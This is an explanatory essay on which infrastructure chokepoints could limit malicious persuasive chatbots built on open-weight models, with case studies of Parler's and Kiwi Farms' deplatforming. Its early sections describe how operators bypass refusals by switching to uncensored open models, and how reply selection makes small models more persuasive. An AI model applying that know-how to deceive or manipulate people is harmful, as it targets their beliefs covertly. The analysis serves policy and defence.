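# Which chokepoints can stop malicious persuasive chatbots built on open models

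## What a malicious persuasive chatbot needs, and who could refuse it

A chatbot is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, with a window to type into. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, which are files of numbers. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI can close a dishonest user's account, but Meta cannot take back a file that someone has downloaded, and that copy keeps working without any contact with Meta.

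A malicious persuasive chatbot is a conversational AI that a person or organisation (the operator) deploys to change people's beliefs or actions by deceit or for a harmful end. The operator usually had no part in training the model. An extremist recruiter's chatbot might pose as a sympathetic counsellor for isolated teenagers and, over some weeks, steer them towards a violent group. In a documented case of covert propaganda, Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, traced at least 686 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) where language models replied to real people's posts in the voice of American conservatives. Menczer, in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, describes more than a thousand automated accounts that he and his colleagues found promoting cryptocurrency scams in mid-2023. They spotted the network because its operators had let through posts that revealed their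 origin, including some in which ChatGPT declined a request. An operator could avoid such refusals by using an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything.

Both networks consisted of accounts that spoke to people uninvited, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for visitors. But both kinds of operation need much the same things, and companies supply most of them. A chokepoint is a service that an operator needs, that few firms supply, and that those firms can refuse. Web hosting is essential to a website, but it isn't a chokepoint because thousands of firms sell it, and an operator turned away by one can go to another. Deplatforming is when a company withdraws its service from a person, community or site. Displacement, which often follows, is when users or activity move to another service.

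### From a downloaded file to an audience

Suppose four people want to promote a conspiracist political movement and get donations. They plan a chatbot that presents itself as a neutral history tutor.

All four need a model, and the obvious place to look is a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where users publish and download models. The hub could refuse to carry a particular model, but other people hold copies and republish them. The developer could attach a licence with an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, but would then have to find out who had broken it. The four could also rent a closed model, where a refusal is more effective because the company can read their requests and shut their accounts. The operators of the network on X began that way. According to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), they launched with ChatGPT and in June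 2024 switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions on content. OpenAI's rules may have pushed them out, or they may have left for convenience, but the network was still posting when Linvill and Warren published at the end of September.

Altering the model is the step most often discussed and perhaps the easiest to skip, because an instruction at the start of each conversation is enough to give a chatbot a persona and a cause. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked seven closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue one side of a policy question with survey participants. The models complied every time in the first experiment and in all but one conversation in the second. Even the most closely supervised products, then, almost never refuse ordinary political argument. Refusals matter more for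 incitement or fraud, but an operator with those aims can download an uncensored model, which someone else has already altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A hub could decline to host such versions, and a cloud company could decline to rent computers for making them. Filters that a developer places around a model offer little help once the weights are released, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as trivial to disable.

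Next, the model has to run somewhere. Our four could buy access from an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and charges for their use, or rent a server from a cloud firm. Either company could refuse them. They could avoid both by self-hosting, which means running the model on a computer they control, as the propaganda network CopyCop has done. Many small models will run on a laptop, but a laptop can handle only a few conversations at once. If their tutor became popular, that limit would push the four towards renting machines from a company that could refuse them.

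The chatbot then needs a place where people can reach it. If that place is an app, Apple and Google decide whether it appears in their stores. A web page depends on a hosting company, a registrar (the firm that leases out the site's name) and usually a network company that shields the site from attack. An account on X, Telegram or Discord depends on that platform. The operator needs only one of these. An operator refused by the app stores can still use a web page, and one refused by a host can move to another, but a site that no network company will protect may not stay up for long if it has determined attackers.

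Finding an audience is harder, and every operator has to do it. Social platforms, search engines and sellers of advertising all stand between a chatbot and its potential users, and any of them can remove it or make it harder to find. The network on X sought an audience by replying to other people's posts, and Axios reported that engagement was fairly low. Linvill, one of the two researchers who had traced the network, thought AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. Even people who already use a chatbot may never see its persuasive message. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), the chatbot had difficulty both finding openings for persuasion and getting users to accept its arguments.

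The final requirement is money. Card networks, payment processors, banks and donation sites can each refuse the four, and app stores can cut off sales made through apps. How much this matters depends on the operator's aim. A recruiter, or a propagandist with a sponsor, does not need income from the public. A fraudster does by definition, though cryptocurrency lets him avoid the banks, and the scams that Menczer's team found already relied on it.

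Judging by these steps alone, an operator depends least on the companies closest to the model and most on those closest to the audience. This holds only if a free model is good enough.

### How persuasive a small open model can be

The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which reports three survey experiments with 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments had 42,357 participants, all adults in the UK; the commonly cited figure of 76,977 counts some people more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.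 An effect of 9 points means that average agreement ended 9 points higher than in the control group, not that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

The team tried two ways to make models more persuasive. In supervised tuning, they trained a model further on conversations that had worked well. In reply selection, the model drafted a dozen or more answers at each turn, a second model scored each one's likely effect, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Model size here means the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

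| Model | No persuasion tuning | Supervised tuning | Reply selection | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | not possible | 8.4 | not possible |

*Effect on agreement in the second experiment, in points on a 100-point scale, against the control group.*

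Reply selection raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and beat a model fifty times its size that did not use selection. Larger models were still more persuasive when tuned identically for general conversation, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.8 points. The smallest model in the study, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had found that the returns to size fall off sharply for single written messages. The small Llama also fell short of the best model of its day, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which reached 11.8 points in the third experiment without any persuasion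 tuning.

Most of the small model's gain in persuasiveness came from the selector that scored its drafts, and almost none came from tuning the small model. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), which announced the study, left out this dependence when it quoted Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The selector was a version of GPT-4o that the team had tuned through OpenAI's service to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. It ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could in principle have refused to tune or run it. The selector also depended on 56,283 conversations with paid participants whose opinions the team had measured before and after. The raw logs are not public, and four people with a laptop do not have such data.

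This is probably not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, open-weight models now trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so an open model could plausibly do the scoring that a 2024 version of GPT-4o did, although the *Science* study did not try one. Second, the study's supplementary results show that in the first experiment Qwen1.5-72B-chat, an open-weight model, scored 8.7 points as Alibaba released it, with no selector or persuasion tuning. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters also scored 8.7, and GPT-4o scored 8.4. An operator who could pay for a server rather than a laptop could therefore have matched GPT-4o in 2024 without using any closed model.

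Supervised tuning is the method an operator could carry out entirely alone, so it matters that studies disagree about whether it works. Across the two Llamas, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) that it worked on a Llama with 8 billion parameters. They had 835 American adults read short texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to enlarge the Supreme Court, and measured each reader's opinion before and after. The version with supervised training on persuasive arguments beat its comparison by d = 0.30, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

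The studies' different baselines explain some of the gap. Hackenburg's team measured the effect of tuning against a competent conversational model that had already been told to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues used a weaker baseline, a version they had trained on conspiracy-theory web pages. That training may have made the model argue badly, so some of their 0.30 may come from undoing the damage. Their participants also read a fixed text, while Hackenburg's conversed with the model for seven turns on average, and a good written argument may count for more when the reader cannot reply.

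A third experiment suggests what supervised tuning might add. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on truthful arguments about harmless subjects, then counted how often it tried to persuade a simulated user without being told to. On conspiracy claims, the rate rose from 23 to 59 per cent. The study measured attempts, not success. If tuning mainly makes a model more likely to take a side, it would add little in Hackenburg's design, where every model was instructed to take one, and rather more elsewhere. This is a guess, which an experiment with both baselines and both formats would settle. The October result from Dalmiere and colleagues deserves some caution because they did not preregister the study, which they acknowledge as an oversight, and because their GPT-4 texts did no better than a neutral sentence, which is odd given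 the rest of this literature.

None of these figures shows whether a chatbot is any better than what campaigns already do, which Chen and colleagues tested directly. Conversations with four closed models raised the share of people in favour of making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The models raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, against 5.9 for the video. The wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked the video, so the team used a figure from their earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. A seven-turn conversation also takes far more of a person's attention than a short video. These results measure changes in the share of people holding a view, so they cannot be compared with the 100-point ratings in the Hackenburg study, and Chen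 and colleagues tested no open-weight model.

Human persuaders, like advertisements, do worse than AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), frontier systems beat world championship debaters and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Coached experts could tie with an AI only when the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length. The advantage seems to come from giving people a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues saw the same pattern, with each extra checkable claim in a conversation associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A small model can also produce claims quickly, though more of them will be wrong. Reply selection lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 points, which would hardly matter to a fraudster. In the one test they ran of deliberate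 lying, telling the largest Llama to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

All of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues describe getting people's attention outside a survey as a critical bottleneck, and they doubt that many people will volunteer for long, demanding political discussions with a machine. The tutor's four operators can get a good enough persuader without asking anyone's permission, but they need permission to reach listeners.

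### Four questions for the record of enforcement

Companies have refused service to unwelcome customers for years. Social networks and forums have lost their hosting, a model-sharing site has lost its card payments, and Apple and Google have taken down apps. Most of these customers did not run chatbots. Asking the same four questions about each case makes it easier to compare them and see which lessons apply to chatbots.

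To understand a ban, readers need to know what the company refused and at which step. News reports tend to use the word for both removal from an app store and loss of a web host, which affect a chatbot very differently.

A service is not a chokepoint if the operator can replace it by the next morning. How quickly he can replace it is only part of the test, since the replacement may be slower, more expensive or harder for visitors to find.

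Companies tend to publish the number of accounts or files they have removed, which measures their own effort. Data on visits, downloads, active users or payments before and after a refusal is much better evidence of its effect, but it is scarcer. Evidence that a refusal changed anyone's beliefs is even scarcer.

A chatbot is harder to shut down for good than a forum. An outage that scatters a forum's members does lasting damage, but a chatbot can start again with one visitor, using a saved copy of its model. Its conversations are also private, so outsiders have no public posts to collect and report to a host or a payment company. Running costs make a chatbot more dependent on other companies, because every reply takes computation. If it grows popular, its operator has to rely again on the firms that sell computing power and handle payments.

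## Parler, 2021: removed from the app stores and Amazon's cloud

Parler was a social network for short posts, similar to Twitter. It opened in 2018, removed as few posts as it could, and drew American conservatives who disliked the rules on larger sites. By December 2020, about 2.3 million people used it each day. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to try to overturn the presidential election. Some of them had used Parler to plan for the day, and afterwards Parler users called for more violence on the site.

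### Three refusals in four days

On 8 January, Google removed Parler from its Play Store, saying the app's weak moderation threatened public safety. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to submit a plan for better moderation. John Matze, Parler's chief executive, announced that the company would not give in to pressure, and Apple removed the app on 9 January. The removals stopped new downloads while Parler was the most popular free app in Apple's store, but people who had already installed it could keep using it.

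Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, had rented servers to Parler since 2018. On 9 January it told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night, saying that Parler had no effective way of enforcing Amazon's rules and posed a "very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline overnight between 10 and 11 January. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, and blamed it on a rush of new users. Smaller suppliers also stopped serving Parler, including Twilio, whose text messages let users confirm their logins.

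Parler sued Amazon on 11 January, alleging that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor and that Parler's contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had acted together, and noted that Amazon did not yet host Twitter's feed. The contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy, and Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts had violated it.

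A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, describes that kind of clause as standard in hosting contracts. Goldman, a law professor, blamed Parler for relying on a single supplier. A chatbot operator who rents from a large cloud company has probably agreed to much the same terms. But the company would see less of what the chatbot writes than Amazon saw on Parler, where it could point to thousands of public posts.

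The ruling did not dismiss Parler's claims, but Parler dropped the federal case on 2 March and filed a new one in a Washington state court the same day. GeekWire reported that the new suit had 15 counts and alleged that Parler had lost "tens of millions" of current and future users. Amazon moved the case to federal court, and The Chronicle reported that Rothstein sent it back to state court in September. Parler had come back online without help from the courts, and by then it had been running on another company's servers for seven months.

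### Five weeks offline

On 17 January Parler put up a web page containing only a notice. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) described the page as bare-bones and reliant on a Russian-owned service. Existing users could log in again from 15 February, after Parler had moved to SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles, but their old posts were gone. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, Matze said the delay occurred because the site had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and because Amazon's decision had put off other suppliers.

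Returning to the app stores took longer. Apple rejected a new version in late February after finding Nazi symbols and slurs through simple searches. It readmitted the app on 17 May, after Parler built an iPhone version that blocked posts its own system labelled as hate. People could still read those posts on Parler's website. Google did not readmit the app until September 2022.

The stricter rules that Parler adopted after the shutdown changed how people wrote. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compares posts from before and after, and reports lower scores for abusive language, measured with Google's Perspective software. The number of news articles promoting conspiracy theories and pseudoscience also fell, but users shared more links to questionable sources. Some of the most abusive users had probably moved elsewhere, which would make the rules look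 more effective than they were. A persuasive chatbot could also easily follow a rule against abuse, because insulting people would not help it persuade them.

Parler never recovered its popularity. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 517,000 downloads in December 2020 and 11,000 in June 2021, when iPhone users could download it again. Election news had faded by then and Parler's board had dismissed its CEO, John Matze, so the removals do not explain the whole drop. It is also unclear how much Parler was worth before them. Parler told the state court that investors had valued it at $1 billion before Amazon acted, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services*. At a 2026 trial over Matze's dismissal, a valuation expert testified that the company was worth little when Matze was fired in late January 2021, as Law360's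 *Parler Wasn't Worth Much When CEO Was Fired, Jury Told* reported.

### Where Parler's users went

The damage to Parler did not make its users give up what they had been reading there. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) followed them with data from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their internet use. Nielsen's two panels covered 112,705 Americans, 76,677 on desktop computers and 36,028 on phones, and the researchers weighted them to represent the country's users. The tracking recorded visits, so it included people who read without posting. The study covered Parler and ten other sites with loose moderation, including Gab, the video site Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

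On its busiest day after the riot, Parler drew 3.5 per cent of the phone panel, compared with a peak of 0.25 per cent in October. Its traffic collapsed when Amazon cut it off. Visits to the other sites rose so much that more people used fringe social media during the shutdown than before it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say that Gab and Rumble prospered, though their estimates combine all ten sites.

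The riot might have sent people to such sites anyway, so a rise in the total does not show that the removal caused it. To separate these effects, the team compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe sites but not on Parler. They matched the groups on demographics and past activity, then measured how each group's chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the period from 11 January to 25 February.

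This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the comparison group's chance of a visit fell from 30 to 24 per cent while the Parler group's fell from 30 to 28. The Parler group would have ended 4 points above where the comparison group's trend would have put it, and the method would attribute those 4 points to the removal. For each person on each day, the model is

Y = γP + λT + δPT + ε

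Y is 1 if the person visited and 0 if not, P is 1 after the removal, and T is 1 for Parler users. The term γ accounts for changes that affected everyone, λ for the existing difference between the groups, δ for the effect of the removal, and ε for the unexplained remainder.

| Sites | Desktop | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| The ten other fringe sites | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| All eleven together | no significant change | no significant change |

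*Effect of the removal on the chance that a Parler user visited on a given day, in percentage points.*

Parler's users made up for its removal by using other sites more often, but their use of mainstream sites such as Facebook and YouTube did not change significantly.

The result depends on the assumption that, without the removal, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Their visits ran in parallel during December, which supports this. But the riot fell between the two periods and may have increased fringe activity more among Parler's users than in the comparison group. If so, the removal prevented some of that increase, and the study would not have detected the effect. With only 344 Parler users, the study could also have missed a modest fall in the total.

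The estimate also combines the effects of all three refusals, since Google and Apple acted between the two periods, and existing users could already log in on some of the final ten days. Visits count equally regardless of length, and opening Telegram counts even if the person was messaging a relative. The study did not measure anyone's beliefs.

The study's largest gap for judging chokepoints is that its treated group includes only people who had used Parler in December. It leaves out the newcomers who were pushing the app to the top of Apple's chart on 8 January, and people who would have joined in February if they had been able to find it. New users like these are the ones an app store can keep out. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that overall online attention to individual influencers fell after platforms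 removed them, which suggests that a ban can reduce reach even when followers have other places to go.

### Banned from Twitter, loyal to Gettr

A second study looked at Gettr, a copy of Twitter for a right-wing audience that opened in July 2021, too late to receive Parler's users during the shutdown. In *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) collected 15 million Gettr posts and compared 454 verified users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had working Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 per cent of the banned group were active on Gettr, against 10 per cent of the others, 69 per cent of whom were active daily on Twitter.

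The podcaster Joe Rogan's brief stay on Gettr in January 2022 showed how much the lack of an alternative mattered. He joined on 2 January, bringing many followers, and left ten days later, complaining about the platform. Many new and existing users left too, but the banned users who had joined in July 2021 stayed at about the same rate as before.

These bans removed individual accounts, not a whole site. The comparison also has a weakness. Twitter does not share the posts of suspended accounts, so Mekacher and colleagues could not check whether the banned people had always been more prolific. Users with accounts on both sites wrote more abusively on Twitter, where they had opponents to quarrel with. In the version published that November, Mekacher and colleagues added that heavier use of Gettr did not bring a substantial rise in abusive language over time. The bans seem to have left people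 posting as much as ever, but to a smaller and mostly inactive audience. On average, only 4 per cent of Gettr's ordinary users were active on a given day. That audience can become more active, however. Portuguese-language Gettr became much more densely connected in the days before rioters attacked government buildings in Brasília in January 2023.

### Would a chatbot be harder to suppress?

Both studies examined networks rather than chatbots, so what they imply for chatbots is open to argument. Part of Parler's trouble was technical, as its engineers needed five weeks to rebuild the service on another company's servers. A chatbot operator with a saved copy of the model could rent another machine and be answering visitors the same day. But an operator who stored user accounts and past conversations only with the company that cut off service would lose them, as Parler lost its old posts.

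Suppliers recognised Parler's name and avoided the company, which could not change its name because users were looking for it. The four people behind the history tutor in the example above could register the same chatbot under a new name with a company that had never heard of them.

Unlike Parler, a chatbot does not get worse when its users scatter, but its operators may find them harder to win back. Parler's users went to Gab and Rumble because they wanted the politics, whereas the tutor's users wanted help with history and had no loyalty to a message they did not know it was promoting. If the tutor disappeared, they would look for another one, and most would probably end up with an ordinary chatbot that had no cause to promote. The tutor's operators would be back online quickly but would have to find each user again.

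An openly extremist chatbot would not lose its users so easily, because they would have come for its views and could be expected to follow it, as Parler's users followed Parler. Gab, which gained from Parler's removal, has since become a chatbot company.

The hardest case may be a recruiter's chatbot that poses as a counsellor. A teenager who has confided in it for weeks has a reason other than politics to follow it, and a single message with a new address would be enough to bring him back. Parler could not restore its returning users' connections to friends who had moved to Telegram, whereas the chatbot's operator needs only the saved conversation to continue it. Removal would hurt this operator mostly by cutting off new recruits, so timing is important. Google, Apple and Amazon all acted after Parler had gathered millions of users. If companies refused service before a chatbot had regular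 users, its operator would have no one to contact with a new address.

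## Kiwi Farms, 2022: cut off by network and security companies

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members pick out individuals to mock, stalk and harass, had a harder time coming back online than Parler, which needed only one willing host. Within two months in 2022, at least ten companies refused to serve Kiwi Farms, and its owner restored it largely by learning to do their work himself. The forum opened in 2013, and its targets have included feminists, trans people and people with disabilities. Some of its targets have killed themselves. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes the attempt to shut the forum down as probably the industry's most extensive effort of that kind. The researchers had been collecting the forum's posts for years, so the case has better figures than most.

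### What keeps a website within reach

A website depends on several companies. A registrar leases it a name, such as kiwifarms.net, which directs browsers to the numerical address of a computer that a host provides. If the registrar takes back the name, the pages still exist, but visitors have to learn a new name.

A site with enemies also needs protection from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker directs many computers to request pages at once until real visitors cannot get through. A teenager can buy such an attack for about $10, according to Vu and colleagues. Cloudflare, a large seller of protection, puts its own computers between visitors and the site, passes on requests that look genuine, and hides the address of the site's server. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, puts the company's share of the world's web traffic at around 20 per cent.

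All of this depends on the networks that carry data between cities and continents. About fifteen of them, the Tier-1 networks, can reach every other network without paying anyone for the connection. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can deliver to. A network can reject the announcement for a site's addresses, or accept traffic meant for the site and discard it, which engineers call blackholing. If every Tier-1 network did either, most of the world could not reach the site, whoever hosted it.

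Companies had been turning Kiwi Farms away long before 2022. Hundreds of server rental firms refused it between 2014 and 2019, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal dropped it in 2016. In July 2021 the registrar DreamHost gave the forum 14 days to leave after a software developer whom its users had harassed died by suicide, and the owner found another registrar. The maker of its forum software revoked its licence in late 2021, but the owner kept running the code and maintained it himself.

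Vu and colleagues found that none of this reduced activity on the forum, though it may have cost the owner money. Posting rose by about half after the Covid-19 lockdowns began in March 2020. The owner could replace the servers and the registrar, and run a forum without card payments. In 2022, companies started refusing to provide services that have far fewer sellers.

### From August to October

On 5 August 2022 a Kiwi Farms member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist and streamer, had committed murders and was planning more. Armed police went to her home. On 22 August Sorrenti started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. A flooding attack the next day cut posting by about 35 per cent, and on 27 and 28 August an internet provider took the forum offline by blackholing its traffic, but activity recovered quickly both times.

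Cloudflare resisted at first. On 31 August it published a policy that did not name Kiwi Farms but said the company would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. Three days later it dropped the forum, citing an "immediate threat to human life" (Axios, *Cloudflare drops service for harassment site Kiwi Farms*, 2022). Cloudflare had contacted the police in several countries and judged that they were moving too slowly. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called the decision "a dangerous one that we are not comfortable with" (Fortune, 2022). He denied that the campaign was the direct reason and, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), expected the forum to move to other providers.

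| Date in 2022 | Who refused | What they withdrew | What happened to the forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Flood protection | Still online at a Russian address behind another protection firm, DDoS-Guard; activity down about 20 per cent |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard | Flood protection | The Russian address went down and activity fell sharply |
| 6 September | hCaptcha | Tests that tell people from bots | Moved behind a smaller protection firm, DiamWall, on servers from the host VanwaTech |
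| 15 September | DiamWall and the provider of .top names | Flood protection and one address | Every address down by 18 September; wholly offline from 19 to 26 September |
| 23 October | Zayo, Lumen, Arelion, GTT and Voxility | Carriage of traffic | Wholly offline from 23 to 29 October |

*The main refusals, as dated by Vu and colleagues. All the carriers in the last row except Voxility are Tier-1 networks, and some of them blocked the forum only intermittently.*

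Cloudflare's decision to drop Kiwi Farms had little effect by itself, because a competitor was ready to take the forum as a customer. The first outage came only after three protection firms and other suppliers had dropped it. While the forum's addresses kept failing, its operators used a Telegram channel to tell members where to find it next. They posted 107 announcements there before the end of the year, and Telegram left the channel up.

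Yen traced the rebuilding through posts by the forum's owner, who calls himself Null. In late September Null was testing a filter that makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle. A single reader hardly notices, but an attacker who sends millions of requests has to solve millions of puzzles. By late October he had moved about seven terabytes of content to new storage and set up servers in several countries, some of which relayed visitors to the main machines. He later bought his own hardware so that no single host could close the forum, and a company he founded, 1776 Solutions, became its host.

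Null could not build his own Tier-1 network, and the carriers remained a problem after the forum returned on 30 October. Another round of blackholing on 22 December cut activity by 70 per cent. Null asked members who were customers of the carriers to complain, and on 14 January 2023 he announced that no Tier-1 network was still blocking the forum.

### What the forum lost

Vu and colleagues had all 10.1 million public posts made by about 59,000 accounts from January 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels and estimates of visits to the forum's six main addresses from the analytics firm Similarweb. To check Similarweb's method, they collected more than 19 million traffic records on their own equipment, grouped them into 30-minute sessions, and found that Similarweb undercounted traffic but followed its ups and downs fairly well (a correlation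 of 0.83).

They then compared the days from 1 July to 2 September with those from 3 September to 31 December. Posts, threads, active users and traffic all fell by about half. When each earlier day was paired with each later day, the later day had fewer posts in roughly 95 per cent of pairs (Cliff's delta was −0.89, where −1 would mean fewer posts in every pair). The outages explain only part of the fall, since they covered 15 of the 120 later days. On 22 October, after almost four weeks back online, the forum's traffic was still at about half its old volume.

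Posting fell because members left; those who stayed posted nearly as often as before. Vu and colleagues divided the old members into a core of 5,159 accounts, which had written 80 per cent of all posts, and 52,430 casual users. About half of the core posted again after 3 September, but only 13 per cent of the casual users did, and the paper counts the other 87 per cent as having left.

That figure almost certainly overstates what the companies achieved. The two groups together include everyone who had posted since 2013, so many of the casual users must have left years before Cloudflare acted. Nobody knows how many of them would have posted in any other four months. The forum also suffered a data breach in the same weeks and made all its members reset their passwords, which may have driven away occasional visitors. The halving of daily activity is better evidence, although at one point Vu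 and colleagues put the fall in users nearer 30 per cent.

The publicity also attracted people to the forum. Searches for it rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and visits doubled for a day. Over the following months, 1,488 new members posted. In their first two weeks, their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher than before for toxicity and identity attacks on Google's Perspective software, and well above the old members' posts. Their scores then fell to the old members' level, by which time they were posting about as often as the core.

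Parler's users moved to rival sites, but there is little sign that Kiwi Farms' members did. Posting on its main competitor, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly. Members gathered on Kiwi Farms' own Telegram channels and returned to the forum when it reopened. At times in October and November, the forum and Telegram together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign, though chat messages tend to be shorter than forum posts. Unlike Horta Ribeiro's team in the Parler study, Vu and colleagues could not follow individuals between sites. They also had no data on offline harassment, which was the reason for the campaign. They add, without figures, that activity at some point regained its earlier level, so the halving may not have lasted.

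### Whether the owner gives up

Vu and colleagues conclude from this record that such action is unlikely to be very effective unless it also stops the people who maintain the site, through arrest, a court order or some other deterrent. They point out that a forum's owner holds a complete copy of it, so after each refusal he needs only a new supplier, and Null was competent and determined enough to become his own. His opponents got bored, and tweets in the campaign, which peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August, fell below 100 a day within a few weeks and had almost stopped two weeks after that, when the forum was about to return. Prosecutors also had little to work with, because Null publicly condemned false police reports and other blatant crimes.

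The forum's history supports the emphasis on the owner. Its longest closure came in early 2017, when Null shut it himself for 19 days because people were harassing his family. That was longer than both outages of 2022 combined. The evidence that arrests work is weaker. American authorities jailed the founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, and its trade spread to smaller markets. They seized RaidForums, a forum for hackers, and successors appeared. Refusals by companies have roughly the same effect when the owner is less stubborn than Null, in that the site closes but the activity continues.

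Two earlier removals fit the same pattern. In 2017 Cloudflare, GoDaddy, Google and other firms dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, after the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. In August 2019 Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board linked to mass shootings. Both sites soon came back, 8chan under the name 8kun. Vu and colleagues give no audience figures for either, so these cases show that such sites can return but not how many readers returned with them.

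Cloudflare called both decisions dangerous. It warned that they would increase the pressure on infrastructure firms to close other sites, probably at the expense of marginalised groups, as Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* recounts. Such firms have acted against very few customers, and in these three cases only after violence or the threat of it had made headlines. A chatbot that deceives people one at a time in private would rarely make such headlines.

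Yen is more sympathetic to these refusals. He accepts that losing Cloudflare taught Null to do without it, but points out that most sites lack the skill or persistence to do the same. He advises policymakers to keep such refusals as a tool and to plan for the few operators who rebuild without the companies that dropped them.

### British demands and an American court

After the outages, Kiwi Farms was unstable in 2023, and from May to July it was mainly on the dark web, which requires a special browser. By late 2025 it was also available on the ordinary web. It stayed online on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare made X and ChatGPT hard to reach for several hours.

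By then Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had begun demanding information from Kiwi Farms and from 4chan, another American message board. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which imposes duties on services with British users, wherever the service is. On 27 August 2025 the two companies sued Ofcom in Washington, asking the court to declare, in effect, that the Act could not be enforced against them (Inside Global Tech, 2025).

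Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom shares the immunity of a foreign state, and that regulating websites is not the kind of commercial activity that would remove that immunity (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect a fine in the United States. All the fines Curcio mentions, including £520,000 imposed in March 2026, are against 4chan.

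Ofcom is having difficulty collecting its fines. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act, according to a report by the political site Guido Fawkes quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors, and three were operating unchanged. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats her evidence as a surrender. He is the forums' lawyer and is campaigning for an American law against foreign regulators, so his verdict needs discounting. But he also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients.

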